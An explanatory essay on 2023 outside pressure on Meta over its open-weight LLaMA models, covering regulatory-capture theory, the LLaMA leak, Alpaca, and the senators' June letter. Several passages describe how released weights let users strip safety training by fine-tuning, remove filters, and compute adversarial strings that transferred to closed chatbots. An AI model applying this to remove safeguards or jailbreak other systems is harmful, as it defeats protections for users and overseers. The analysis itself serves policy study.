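# Outside pressure on Meta over its open-weight AI models in 2023, and what it shows about the charge of regulatory capture

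## Open weights, closed models and the charge of regulatory capture

In 2023 Meta released its LLaMA language models more freely than its main rivals released theirs. It intended the first set for approved researchers, but someone leaked it, and in July Meta offered a second set, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. Two US senators, several nonprofits and protesters at a small street demonstration objected that this was dangerous. Defenders of open AI usually replied to such objections that safety arguments serve companies with closed models, because rules against open release would suppress those companies' competitors. This reply is called the capture charge here, after regulatory capture, the economists' term for when public rules are bent to serve the industry they govern.

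The dispute over open weights has outlasted the models that started it. In July 2026, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argued for open models by comparing them to the open-source software that runs most of the internet. The same month, Asad Ramzanali urged a US Senate committee to require developers to test their models before release, but not to let any test amount to a ban on open models (*Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, 2026).

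### What a holder of the weights can do

A trained language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the outputs are good enough. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) puts the computing cost of training a leading model of the time at $10–100 million. The finished weights, however, usually fit in a file of less than 256 gigabytes. Using them requires the code that describes the model's structure and code to run the model, which a competent programmer can write. Anyone who has the file and both pieces of code can use the model on their own machines without the maker's knowledge.

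A developer can instead keep the weights and offer access to the model. People who used OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 sent requests over the internet to OpenAI's computers, which ran the model and returned answers. Programmers did the same through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. OpenAI could filter requests, turn customers away or change the model at any time. A model offered only this way is a closed model, and the main closed labs in 2023 were OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download.

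The difference between open and closed models matters most for safeguards. Makers usually give a model safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests, and may add a separate filter. Once the weights are released, the filter is the easier of the two to remove. Seger and colleagues report that a user could disable the one on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting a single line of code. Undoing the safety training takes fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost. A company that sells fine-tuning through an API can inspect the data its customers send, but nobody inspects fine-tuning done on a private machine. Seger and colleagues estimate that a graduate-level course in machine learning would be enough preparation for fine-tuning, although teaching a model a new dangerous skill also requires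 a suitable data set, which may be hard to assemble.

Open weights can also help people attack other companies' models. Researchers used the weights of Llama 2 and another open model, Vicuna, to compute strings of characters that made a model obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Released weights also cannot be recalled. If a flaw turns up later, the maker can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it, and malicious users have good reason to keep the flawed one.

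People like open models for these same freedoms. Outsiders can study, repair and build on them, and no single company decides who gets to. Seger and colleagues accepted that openness had so far done much more good than harm, but they argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, drew the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argued that a general-purpose model, like a pen or a computer, cannot be made incapable of harm. The only sure way to prevent misuse, he reasoned, would therefore be to let almost nobody hold the full model. Those few would then have far more power than people who could use it only through a restricted service, and anyone who wanted that power would try to steal the weights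 or pay to train their own model. The essay criticised a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most advanced models. Howard wrote that a licensing board would open "an extremely strong path to regulatory capture". He added that many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google, or to organisations funded by those companies' investors.

Both sides often say "open source" when they mean open weights. In software, "open source" has had a formal definition since 1998, with ten criteria for the licence, including that it must not discriminate between users or fields of use. Llama 2 does not meet the definition, because its licence kept firms with more than 700 million monthly users from using it commercially and barred everyone from training other language models on its output. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition,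 called Meta's use of the label misleading. The licence hardly matters for safety, since its terms will not deter someone planning a crime. It matters more for the capture charge, because a company that gives its weights away under such terms is still protecting its own commercial position.

### What counts as capture

The modern theory of regulatory capture goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry may want the state to provide subsidies, control the entry of new rivals, act against substitute products, or help fix prices. Unlike a barrier to entry, a cash subsidy has the drawback that every newcomer will claim a share of it.

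Stigler's worked example was the weight limit on trucks. Every US state had one by the early 1930s, and there was a good public reason, since heavy trucks damage roads. Stigler compared the limits across the 48 states. They were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where the highways were better, as one would hope. But they were also looser where the railways' average haul was long, which is where trucks threatened the railways least. Together, those factors accounted for about half of the variation in the limits on four-wheel trucks. The railways' influence was plain in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

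An open-weight model is a free substitute for a closed lab's paid service, and it lets newcomers who could not afford to train their own model enter the business. Under Stigler's theory, a closed lab with political influence should want open-weight models restricted.

Stigler's method is a poor guide to whether any lab got such a restriction, or tried to. He thought one should deduce a rule's purpose from its effects, by looking for whoever gained. (The phrase "regulatory capture" is not his, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.) Carpenter and Moss (2014) object in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that every rule moves money around, so a search for winners always succeeds. By their definition, regulation is captured only when it moves repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of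 the industry itself". An industry may profit from a rule by accident, or because a rule that serves the public also suits it.

Carpenter and Moss therefore ask three things of anyone who alleges capture:

- an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
- a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

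This is a high bar, and they admit that it will miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are the more common error. The standard is hard to apply to open weights because the two sides disagree about what is in the public interest. A restriction moves policy towards the public interest if Seger and colleagues are right about future models, and away from it if Howard is right. Nobody can settle the capture charge without taking some view of the danger, which is a problem for those who use the charge as a reason not to discuss the danger.

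Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one, from weak capture, where industry influence has made a rule worse but it still does some net good. They accept that groups outside industry can also bend rules to their own ends, such as activists who value safety more than the general public does. That could be a fair complaint against AI campaigners, but it differs from the capture charge because it doesn't require any closed lab to be involved.

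### Baptists and bootleggers

Bruce Yandle published the version of the theory that reached the AI debate in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983, when he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. The name comes from two groups that wanted laws closing bars on Sundays. Baptists wanted them because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted them because they had no legal competition on the days bars were closed. The two groups could support the same laws without deceiving each other or even talking.

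Sixteen years later, Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* how to recognise such a pairing. The Baptists supply the moral case, and the bootleggers spend some of their expected profit on the politics. Bootleggers care about the details of the rule. Baptists might support a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, but bootleggers never would, because they want less competition without any drop in consumption. The signs Yandle lists include exemptions for existing producers, stricter standards for new ones and rules that prescribe a particular technology. His best example was a 1977 US clean-air law that required costly scrubbers on every new coal-fired power plant, even one that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the law, as did interests tied to the dirty coal of the eastern states.

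Marc Andreessen applied the bootleggers-and-Baptists argument to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June 2023 (Andreessen, 2023). Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and sat on Meta's board. He described people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists. The bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulatory barriers gave them a cartel protected from start-ups and open source. He also wrote that anyone who receives a salary or grant "to foster AI panic" is "probably a Bootlegger", referring to universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets. He argued that sincere Baptists, even when they are right, end up as cover for the bootleggers. He proposed, among other things, that open source should face no regulatory barriers at all.

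In July, Marc Andreessen said more bluntly on his firm's podcast that big companies want "a government-protected cartel" and are lobbying for protection against open source as well as start-ups (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’*). A spokesperson for the firm, a16z, declined to give examples of the companies he meant. That autumn, Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, made a similar accusation against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic by name.

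Andreessen changed Yandle's theory in two ways that affect what evidence could support it. Yandle's Baptists get what they wanted, since the bars do close, whereas Andreessen's are dupes who are left wondering what went wrong. Yandle's bootleggers also profit from the restriction itself, but Andreessen counts paid critics as bootleggers. A salaried researcher at a think tank gains nothing when a rival of OpenAI shuts down, unless the salary comes from OpenAI or its part-owners, and having a job is not evidence that it does. The scholar Alan Jacobs objected in his annotations to the essay that one of the links Andreessen gave for his paid critics led to work by Stanford researchers who had found many benefits in AI along with some causes for concern. Jacobs also remarked that Andreessen, who stood to grow richer from AI, never examined his own motives.

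### Three versions of the charge

Andreessen's essay mixes accusations that need different evidence. The harshest is that the safety argument is a pretext, made by people who do not believe it or who speak for labs that knowingly use it that way. The phrase "probably a Bootlegger" amounts to this accusation.

In the alliance version, the campaigners are sincere, but the rules they seek benefit the closed labs. This version is closest to Yandle's account, and it can be true even when the rule is good. Andreessen's example of reform gone wrong was the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law of 2010, which he believed had left the big banks bigger. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes how the economist Sam Peltzman uses the same law to argue, more mildly, that rules that make banks or medicines safer can be worth having on balance and still cost small firms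 more than they can bear.

The dependence version of the charge is that money, jobs or social ties to the labs shape what campaigners and officials think, or whom they go after, without anyone lying. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar James Kwak (2014) developed this idea for bank regulators. He argued that Wall Street won them over partly by convincing them that deregulation was good for the public, and that influences other than evidence helped it do so. As ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, summarises his mechanisms, regulators lean towards the views of people they regard as their own kind, look up to or know socially.

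Critics from outside the closed labs are a useful test of the regulatory capture charge because they had no employer's product to protect. Anyone who makes the charge against them has to show some other link to the labs' interests, and the links to look for depend on the version of the charge.

| Version | Critics' funding | Choice of targets | Demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretext | Money or instructions from a closed lab, probably hidden | Meta and other open releasers, with silence about the closed labs | Rules that stop open release and leave the closed labs' business alone |
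| Alliance | Any source, while the labs lobby for the same rules with their own money | Whomever the campaigners think dangerous, closed labs included | Rules whose details cost the closed labs less than their rivals, and which the labs support |
| Dependence | Grants from the labs' founders or investors, and staff who move between the two | Gentler treatment of labs where friends and funders work | The labs' own picture of the problem, where critics without such ties ask for something else |

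A critic's choice to target Meta is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because Meta was the large company releasing its model weights, and anyone sincerely worried about open weights would have started there. We can learn more from whether the same critic also confronted the closed labs over something those labs would mind losing.

Demands are better evidence, if one reads their details as Yandle advises. A call to halt the training of all large models resembles a ban on Sunday drinking, which no bootlegger would want. A call for licensing is harder to classify. A licence burdens every developer, but a company with a large legal department can comply more easily, and if the licence also requires control over who uses the model, an open-weight developer may be unable to comply at all. Thresholds are ambiguous too. In November 2023 Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* reported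 complaints about the threshold in President Biden's executive order on AI, which singled out models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A threshold that high spares small firms and applies first to the largest developers, including closed labs, which is roughly the opposite of the stricter standards for newcomers that Yandle warned about. Platformer also observed that some of the big companies' challengers were asking the government to step in.

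The dependence version is the hardest to test. Its theorist, Kwak (2013), wrote in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* that the difficult part of his work was telling cultural capture apart from plain ideology. A regulator may side with the banks because he spends time with bankers, or he may spend time with them because he already agreed with the banks. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded that capture was still hard to prove, since any regulatory decision has more than enough causes to explain it. The same problem arises when someone who worries about AI takes a grant from a donor who shares that worry. The grant shows a tie, but to show that the tie changed anything, one would have to compare that person with others who had the same fears and no such grant, or find a case where the donor's interests conflicted with the stated fears and see which the person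 followed.

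## How the first LLaMA weights were released and leaked, February to March 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a set of language models that researchers could apply to use. Within about a week, the weights had leaked and anyone could download them. What critics could fairly blame Meta for depends partly on how much of this outcome it chose.

### The terms of the release

Meta described the four LLaMA models as having 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. *LLaMA*, the technical paper from Meta's researchers (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), gives more precise counts of 6.7, 13.0, 32.5 and 65.2 billion.

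These models were small for what they could do. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, and Google's PaLM had 540 billion. Touvron and colleagues trained smaller models for longer, on up to 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They objected that earlier research, which looked for the best model from a fixed amount of computing power for training, ignored the computing power needed to run the model afterwards. Training the largest model took about 21 days on 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 chips. The 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most tests and could run on a single chip. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the 65-billion-parameter model scored 63.4%, compared with 43.9% for GPT-3 and 69.3% for PaLM.

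In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta argued that few researchers could study large language models because few had the computers to train or run them, and that this was holding back work on bias, toxic output and misinformation. It said smaller models would let more people take part. "To maintain integrity and prevent misuse", Meta chose a non-commercial research licence. It would decide case by case whether to give access to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial laboratories. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote on Instagram that the company was "committed to this open model of research". Fortune (2023) reported that Meta was not yet using LLaMA in its own products.

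According to the instructions in *LLaMA*, the code repository released with the paper, applicants for the weights filled in a Google form. If Meta approved them, it emailed a signed link (a web address with a built-in credential), which they pasted into a download script. The code for running the models was already public, so the weights were the main thing Meta held back. The New York Times (2023) reported that Meta released LLaMA to 4,000 researchers outside the company and soon had more than 100,000 requests. Once an approved researcher had the files, the licence was the only restriction on copying them.

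Meta knew fairly little about the risks of the models it was releasing. Touvron and colleagues tested them for toxic text, stereotypes and false answers. They found that the larger models tended to produce more toxic text, and wrote that such tests were "not sufficient to fully understand the risks". They did not report testing whether the models could help with fraud or malicious software, two of the first uses that worried outsiders.

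### The leak and the takedown notices

On Friday 3 March, someone posted a torrent of the models on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online*. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) names the poster as "llamanon" and dates the post to the day before. A torrent lets people download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server that a company could ask someone to switch off.

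CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* describes how somebody then opened a pull request (a public proposal to change a project's files) on Meta's page at the code-hosting site GitHub, asking the company to add the torrent link.

Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who publishes code as shawwn, made the download much faster. In the transcript of an interview with The Verge, he said the torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. One contained the signed link that Meta had sent to the leaker, and it still worked. Presser told his followers, and for about two hours people could download the leaked model from Meta's servers. Meta shut the link off at around two in the morning. Presser left a party, spent 90 minutes copying everything to a storage service that charged nothing for downloads, and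 pointed his script, llama-dl, at the new copy.

Presser doubted that the leaker worked for Meta. He thought the company could identify the person by matching the link against its list of approved applicants, though doing so would not bring the files back.

Meta would not tell The Verge whether the files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who had access to both the official and leaked versions, compared them and found that they matched. In a public statement, which Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* printed at length, Meta conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its release strategy as a balance of "responsibility and openness". The company also said it would keep sharing its research (Guzman, 2023, *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*).

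Meanwhile, Meta was asking websites to remove the copies. On Hugging Face, a site where people share models, osanseviero announced in *Legal issue(s)* that Meta had requested a takedown for "unauthorized distribution". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users not to upload the weights. In a copyright notice of 20 March, Meta (2023) demanded that GitHub stop hosting Presser's llama-dl. GitHub applied the notice to Presser's repository and 402 copies made by other users.

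These notices made the weights less convenient to find but could not withdraw them. Presser's repository held a script for downloading the weights, so removing it did not affect the torrent. He had already written on the project's page that "the torrent isn't going anywhere". Neko Institute of Science's Hugging Face page, *LLaMA-7B-HF*, offered a converted copy of the smallest model. It also offered a torrent of all four sizes labelled 4 April 2023, two weeks after the GitHub notice.

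### Running it at home

The leak would have mattered much less if only data centres could run the models. The main obstacle to running them elsewhere is memory, because a computer needs to hold all the weights at once to run a model at a reasonable speed. Meta supplied the weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, so the 65-billion-parameter model needed about 130 gigabytes (GB). The A100, a chip that researchers commonly rented, had at most 80 GB. The size of the download matches this calculation, since the four models have 117.4 billion parameters in total, which take up 234.8 GB at two bytes each, and the complete set of files that shawwn listed came to 235.2 GB.

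Quantization rounds each two-byte weight to a coarser value that takes less space. At four bits, or half a byte, a weight can have only 16 different values before scaling. This makes the model somewhat less accurate, but it needs only a quarter of the memory.

| Model | Memory at two bytes per parameter | Memory at four bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 13 billion | 26 GB | 6.5 GB |
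| 33 billion | 66 GB | 16.5 GB |
| 65 billion | 130 GB | about 33 GB |

On 10 March, a week after the leak, Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA at four bits on a MacBook. In the original instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison later quoted, Gerganov warned that he had "hacked" it together in an evening and did not know if it worked properly. It did work, and Willison ran the smallest model on his laptop the night of the release and the 13-billion-parameter one the next morning. He recorded in *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro* that the smallest model's file shrank from 13 GB to 3.9 GB. The smaller file is slightly larger than four bits per weight would make it, because the format also stores scaling factors for the rounded weights.

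Others soon ran the smallest model on cheaper machines. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, noted that by 12 March someone had it running on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized hobbyist computer, with 4 GB of memory. The next day someone else ran it on a Pixel 6 phone. Both were too slow to be of much practical use. The Raspberry Pi took about ten seconds per token, or about 17 minutes for a paragraph of a hundred tokens, and the phone was slower still. The laptop, however, produced text in seconds. Willison had expected to wait years for a GPT-3-class model that he could run on his own hardware.

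LLaMA was still awkward to use. It had been trained to continue text, not to answer requests, so users had to phrase a question as the opening of a passage that would contain the answer. It also had no safety training. Willison tested it with the opening of a step-by-step guide to raising the dead, which ChatGPT had refused to provide on ethical grounds. LLaMA continued with a garbled description of a book on witchcraft.

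### Alpaca

On 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University showed in *Alpaca* how cheaply someone could turn the raw model into an assistant. They fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions. They started with 175 examples of instructions and answers written by people, then had text-davinci-003, a model that OpenAI sold access to, generate 52,000 more like them for less than $500. The fine-tuning took three hours on eight A100 chips, which would have cost less than $100 to rent.

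The five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times. This is weak evidence that the models were equally good, since the judges had built one of them and the test covered only single requests. Taori and colleagues acknowledged the test's limits and also found that Alpaca gave the wrong capital for Tanzania and wrote fluent misinformation.

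Even so, Alpaca showed why LLaMA's release mattered commercially. OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its output to develop competing models, and a university team had imitated one of its paid products for less than $600. Meta had paid most of the real cost by training LLaMA. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the researchers, told the student newspaper that much of Alpaca's performance came from LLaMA and that the base model was "still a key bottleneck" (The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023)).

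The Alpaca team published its data and code because it thought the recipe was so simple that withholding them would prevent little. It accepted that the recipe could help people with bad intentions, but thought the benefits to research outweighed this. It held back Alpaca's weights while it asked Meta for guidance. It also released a public demonstration with a content filter and a hidden statistical mark in the output, but withdrew it on 21 March, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". The code stayed online, so others could still build their own versions, which the team could not supervise. By early April, users had copied the code more than 2,400 times.

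Alpaca does not seem to have depended on the leak, since its team treated Meta's licence as binding. *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted the irony that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules.

### First reactions

Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" and called open-sourcing such models "a terrible idea". Willison worried about automated romance scams, disinformation and radicalisation. He thought companies such as OpenAI had now lost the limited control they had over such uses.

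Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two researchers who write about exaggerated claims for AI, doubted that a wave of misuse was coming. They agreed that LLaMA was now the most capable language model available to the public. But slightly weaker models, such as GPT-J, had been available for years, and they had found no documented cases of the malicious use that others kept predicting. In AI as Normal Technology's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, they argued that disinformation was already very cheap to produce, so making it cheaper would change little. This answers the warning about disinformation well, but it is a weaker answer to the one about phishing, because tailoring a message to its victim used to take a person's time.

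Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people did not own the hardware to run the largest version at all, "let alone efficiently". Within days, quantization had cut the memory that version needed to about 33 GB, which would fit on an expensive laptop, but most people still did not own a machine that could run it. Biderman also worried that the leak would damage trust between companies and academics and make future releases harder.

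Supporters of open access also made arguments that were not about research. Di Ferrante thought that open systems helped prevent a monopoly in which only "OpenAI et al." could offer complex models. Presser accepted that language models might become too dangerous for individuals to experiment with within the next ten years, but he thought they were not that dangerous yet. Seger and colleagues largely agreed with him but expected the danger sooner.

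One early warning did come from a closed lab. On the Monday after the leak, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter that every additional model in circulation meant "rolling the dice" on someone discovering a dangerous capability. He said this was why policy discussions were moving towards controlling models and the computers that train them. According to CyberScoop, he also described Meta as exploiting an "open access" niche to set itself apart from competitors. Clark's company stood to gain from such controls, but people with no product to protect, such as Ladish, were raising similar worries that week.

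In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Jim Waldo argued in *Open-Source LLMs* that governments could no longer control the technology by dictating what research a few large firms might do, because too many people in too many countries were now working on it. Governments could still regulate how people used the models, they argued. Their argument about control holds for models already in circulation, but a government could still restrict the release of new ones, since training a strong base model from scratch remained far beyond most hobbyists' means.

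### Leak or release?

"Leak" is accurate in the ordinary sense, because Meta set conditions, approved recipients one at a time, and never authorised the 4chan user to pass the files on. If the figures in The New York Times are right, most people who asked for LLaMA were not among the first 4,000 to get it. Meta also responded as if the files had leaked, cutting off the exposed link within hours and sending takedown notices for weeks.

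Meta had never treated LLaMA as a secret, though the word "leak" suggests one. Its announcement said it was "publicly releasing" the model, and Touvron and colleagues described the models as "released openly". In May, an article in the NZ Herald described the February release as a decision to give away Meta's "AI crown jewels". The vetting was loose enough to let in Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user who ran the 13-billion-parameter model as a chatbot, which people then prompted to produce hate speech. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, Ortega said he had downloaded the model legitimately.

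The number of recipients also made a leak likely. If 4,000 people held the files and each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing them on, the chance that nobody did so would be 0.999 to the power of 4,000, or about 2%. Even if each person's chance were one in ten thousand, the files would get out about a third of the time. The person on 4chan broke Meta's rules, but any one of the thousands of recipients could have defeated them. Meta's plan therefore made a leak probable even if Meta didn't want one, which is roughly how the two US senators read the episode in June.

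## The senators' letter to Meta of June 2023

On 6 June 2023, three months after LLaMA leaked, two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had let it happen. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Three weeks earlier, they had heard Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, ask the government to license powerful AI models, and some defenders of open models suspected that his request was connected to the letter.

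### The case against Meta

In their U.S. Senate letter (2023), Blumenthal and Hawley put the word "leak" in quotation marks. They wrote that the full model had appeared online "regrettably, but predictably", and that Meta should have known it would spread. They added that although Meta called it a leak, its chief AI scientist had said that open models were key to the company's commercial success. Their skepticism was fair, since Meta's plan relied on thousands of recipients keeping the files to themselves. Calling the release "unrestrained" was less fair, since Meta had at least made people apply.

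The senators feared that people would use LLaMA for spam, fraud, malware, harassment and invasions of privacy. Their best evidence was that ChatGPT would refuse to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needed money, while LLaMA would write it. The difference came from safety training, which Meta could have given LLaMA too, though anyone with the weights could then have undone it.

The senators' examples of actual misuse were weaker, and only two involved LLaMA. People had used it to write profiles and messages on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had taken down its chatbot, Alpaca. The senators blamed Alpaca's removal on its false and troubling answers and left out its running costs, although the headline of the article they cited mentioned both. Their more serious examples, such as pornographic deepfakes, malware and obscene material involving children, came from the image generator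 Stable Diffusion or from ChatGPT, which is a closed model. They also seem to have garbled a statistic. They wrote that deepfakes of real people feature women "96% of the time", but according to the headline in their footnote, 96% was the share of deepfake videos that were pornographic. The senators showed that LLaMA would help with a scam, but not that anyone had used it for one.

The senators' main complaint was that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" before the release. They said LLaMA's technical paper and its model card, a short document on a model's uses and limits, contained little beyond measurements of bias. This was largely right, because Meta's researchers had reported no tests of whether LLaMA could help with fraud or malware. The senators went too far in adding that Meta seemed not even to have considered the ethics of releasing it publicly,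 because Meta had said in February that it chose a restrictive licence to prevent misuse. They also needed to ask what Meta had assessed in private, since published documents could not show this.

### The nine questions

The senators gave Meta nine days, until 15 June, to answer nine questions. In shortened form, they asked:

1. How did Meta assess the risk that LLaMA would spread beyond approved researchers? How many people did it approve, how did it vet them, and whom did it consult?
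2. What has Meta done since then to limit the damage, including tracking fraud and spam aimed at users of its own platforms?
3. What did it do during and after training to keep the model from helping with fraud, self-harm and cybercrime?
4. Has it changed its policies on sharing models and data?
5. Did it consider other ways of giving researchers access, such as an API or a restricted environment run by Meta?
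6. Does it have rules about which models should not be public, based for example on their abilities or size?
7. How does it weigh risks before a public release, and can it publish this in a form like the "system card" that OpenAI published for GPT-4?
8. Did it train LLaMA on any data from users of Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp?
9. When does it use people's personal data for AI research?

The senators come closest to arguing for closed models in the fifth and sixth questions, where they invite Meta to explain why it didn't keep the weights to itself. The last two questions have little to do with open weights and belong to a longer dispute between Congress and Meta over privacy. The senators reminded Zuckerberg that Meta was already under a consent decree, a binding settlement, with the Federal Trade Commission. They did not ask Meta to withdraw LLaMA or to promise not to release another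 model.

The letter had no legal force. Congress would have needed a subpoena to compel an answer, and the senators only asked "respectfully" and named no penalty for not replying. But they could hold hearings and write bills, and they told Meta that Congress was considering both. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a think tank, told VentureBeat that such a letter carried an unspoken "or else". He expected lawmakers to pressure the companies that host open models next, which could restrict open source without any formal rule.

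Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but he told Meta's staff that week that the company remained committed to open science. When Blumenthal brought up the letter at a hearing on 25 July, almost six weeks after the deadline, he did not mention a reply. Meta may have answered privately.

### Praise for open source and for OpenAI

The letter contains mixed evidence of regulatory capture. The senators called open-source software "an extraordinary resource" for science and said that outsiders with the full model could do research that GPT-4 and Google's Bard did not readily allow. They also warned that concentrating AI expertise in a few companies "threatens to further entrench incumbent tech firms". Jeremy Howard and Marc Andreessen raised the same worry that year, and a lobbyist for a closed lab would have had little reason to include it. The praise is weaker evidence against capture,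 because politicians often praise an industry before criticising it.

On the other hand, the senators wrote that companies could update and control centralised models more effectively, "at least at this stage". They also compared Meta's thin documentation with the "more extensive" material that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT and GPT-4. OpenAI was a competitor of Meta, and its chief executive had just testified before the senators.

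OpenAI was an odd choice as a model of transparency. At the hearing in May, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had told the same senators that nobody outside OpenAI knew what data GPT-4 was trained on. Meta had published LLaMA's size and the amount of text it was trained on, and had said the data was public. Blumenthal and Hawley gave OpenAI credit for telling the public more than Meta had about its model's dangers, but gave Meta little credit for telling the public more about how its model was made.

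Even so, the senators could ask for better documentation without asking for closed models. A company can publish a system card for a model whose weights it gives away, and in their seventh question they asked Meta to do roughly that.

### What Altman had asked for

Altman's testimony of 16 May is the main reason people connected the letter with OpenAI. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he proposed licensing and testing requirements for AI models above some threshold of capability. When Senator John Kennedy pressed him for details, Altman listed three measures:

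- a new agency that could grant licences and take them away;
- safety tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet;
- audits by independent experts.

Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules himself. Altman replied, "I love my current job." Kennedy was openly inviting regulatory capture by suggesting that the head of the leading AI company might regulate AI.

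But Altman did not ask for rules against models like LLaMA. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a new law should not hold back small companies, researchers or open-source models. He said the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computing power used in training, though he would prefer one based on dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people or helping to create new biological agents. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was not meant for what models could do at the time. LLaMA was less capable than GPT-4, so it would presumably have needed no licence.

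Later in the hearing, Altman said that regulatory pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google". He warned against burdens that OpenAI could handle and a smaller company could not. By Yandle's test, a bootlegger would want the opposite.

Altman's exemption can also be read less generously, because it protected open models only while they were weak. If Meta gave away a model as capable as GPT-4, it would need a licence. The licensing agency could revoke that licence but could not get the weights back, so it might refuse to license open release at all. Altman did not say whether it should. His proposal would have left hobbyists alone but could still have restricted the one kind of open model that threatened OpenAI's business.

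The other witnesses disagreed about whether to create a new agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM, a large, established company, opposed one and wanted existing regulators to police particular uses of AI. Marcus supported an agency but called regulatory capture an "obvious peril", because heavy requirements could keep out small companies while accomplishing nothing.

Both senators raised the danger of regulatory capture themselves. Hawley said that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and proposed instead letting people harmed by AI sue the companies. Altman said he thought people could already sue, and that clearer laws would be good. Blumenthal warned that "rules can enable the big guys to get bigger", and that companies would easily outmaneuver a regulator without enough money and scientists.

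Knowing about capture doesn't protect anyone from it, least of all from the kind James Kwak described, which works through friendliness and respect. Blumenthal was friendly to the companies. He thanked OpenAI and IBM for meeting privately with the subcommittee's members and "helping to guide what we're going to do", and he found the industry's willingness to take part genuine. This is evidence for the dependence version of the capture charge, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI changed what he wanted. IBM had the same kind of access, yet by July Blumenthal had concluded that the country needed a new agency, which IBM opposed.

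### The objections of open-source supporters

The announcement of the letter, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, encouraged the suspicion. It said the letter followed the May hearing, and it listed Altman first among the witnesses. William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, which makes tools for building AI models, told VentureBeat that he did not want to feed conspiracy theories, but that it "almost feels like OpenAI and Congress are working together now".

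Steven Weber, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, suspected Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer. He thought the company was "running scared" of open models, as it had been of the free operating system Linux in the late 1990s, when it compared open-source software to a cancer. Thierer argued more broadly that open source is an easy target for both officials, who dislike it because it is hard to control, and companies that sell closed software, which dislike it as competition.

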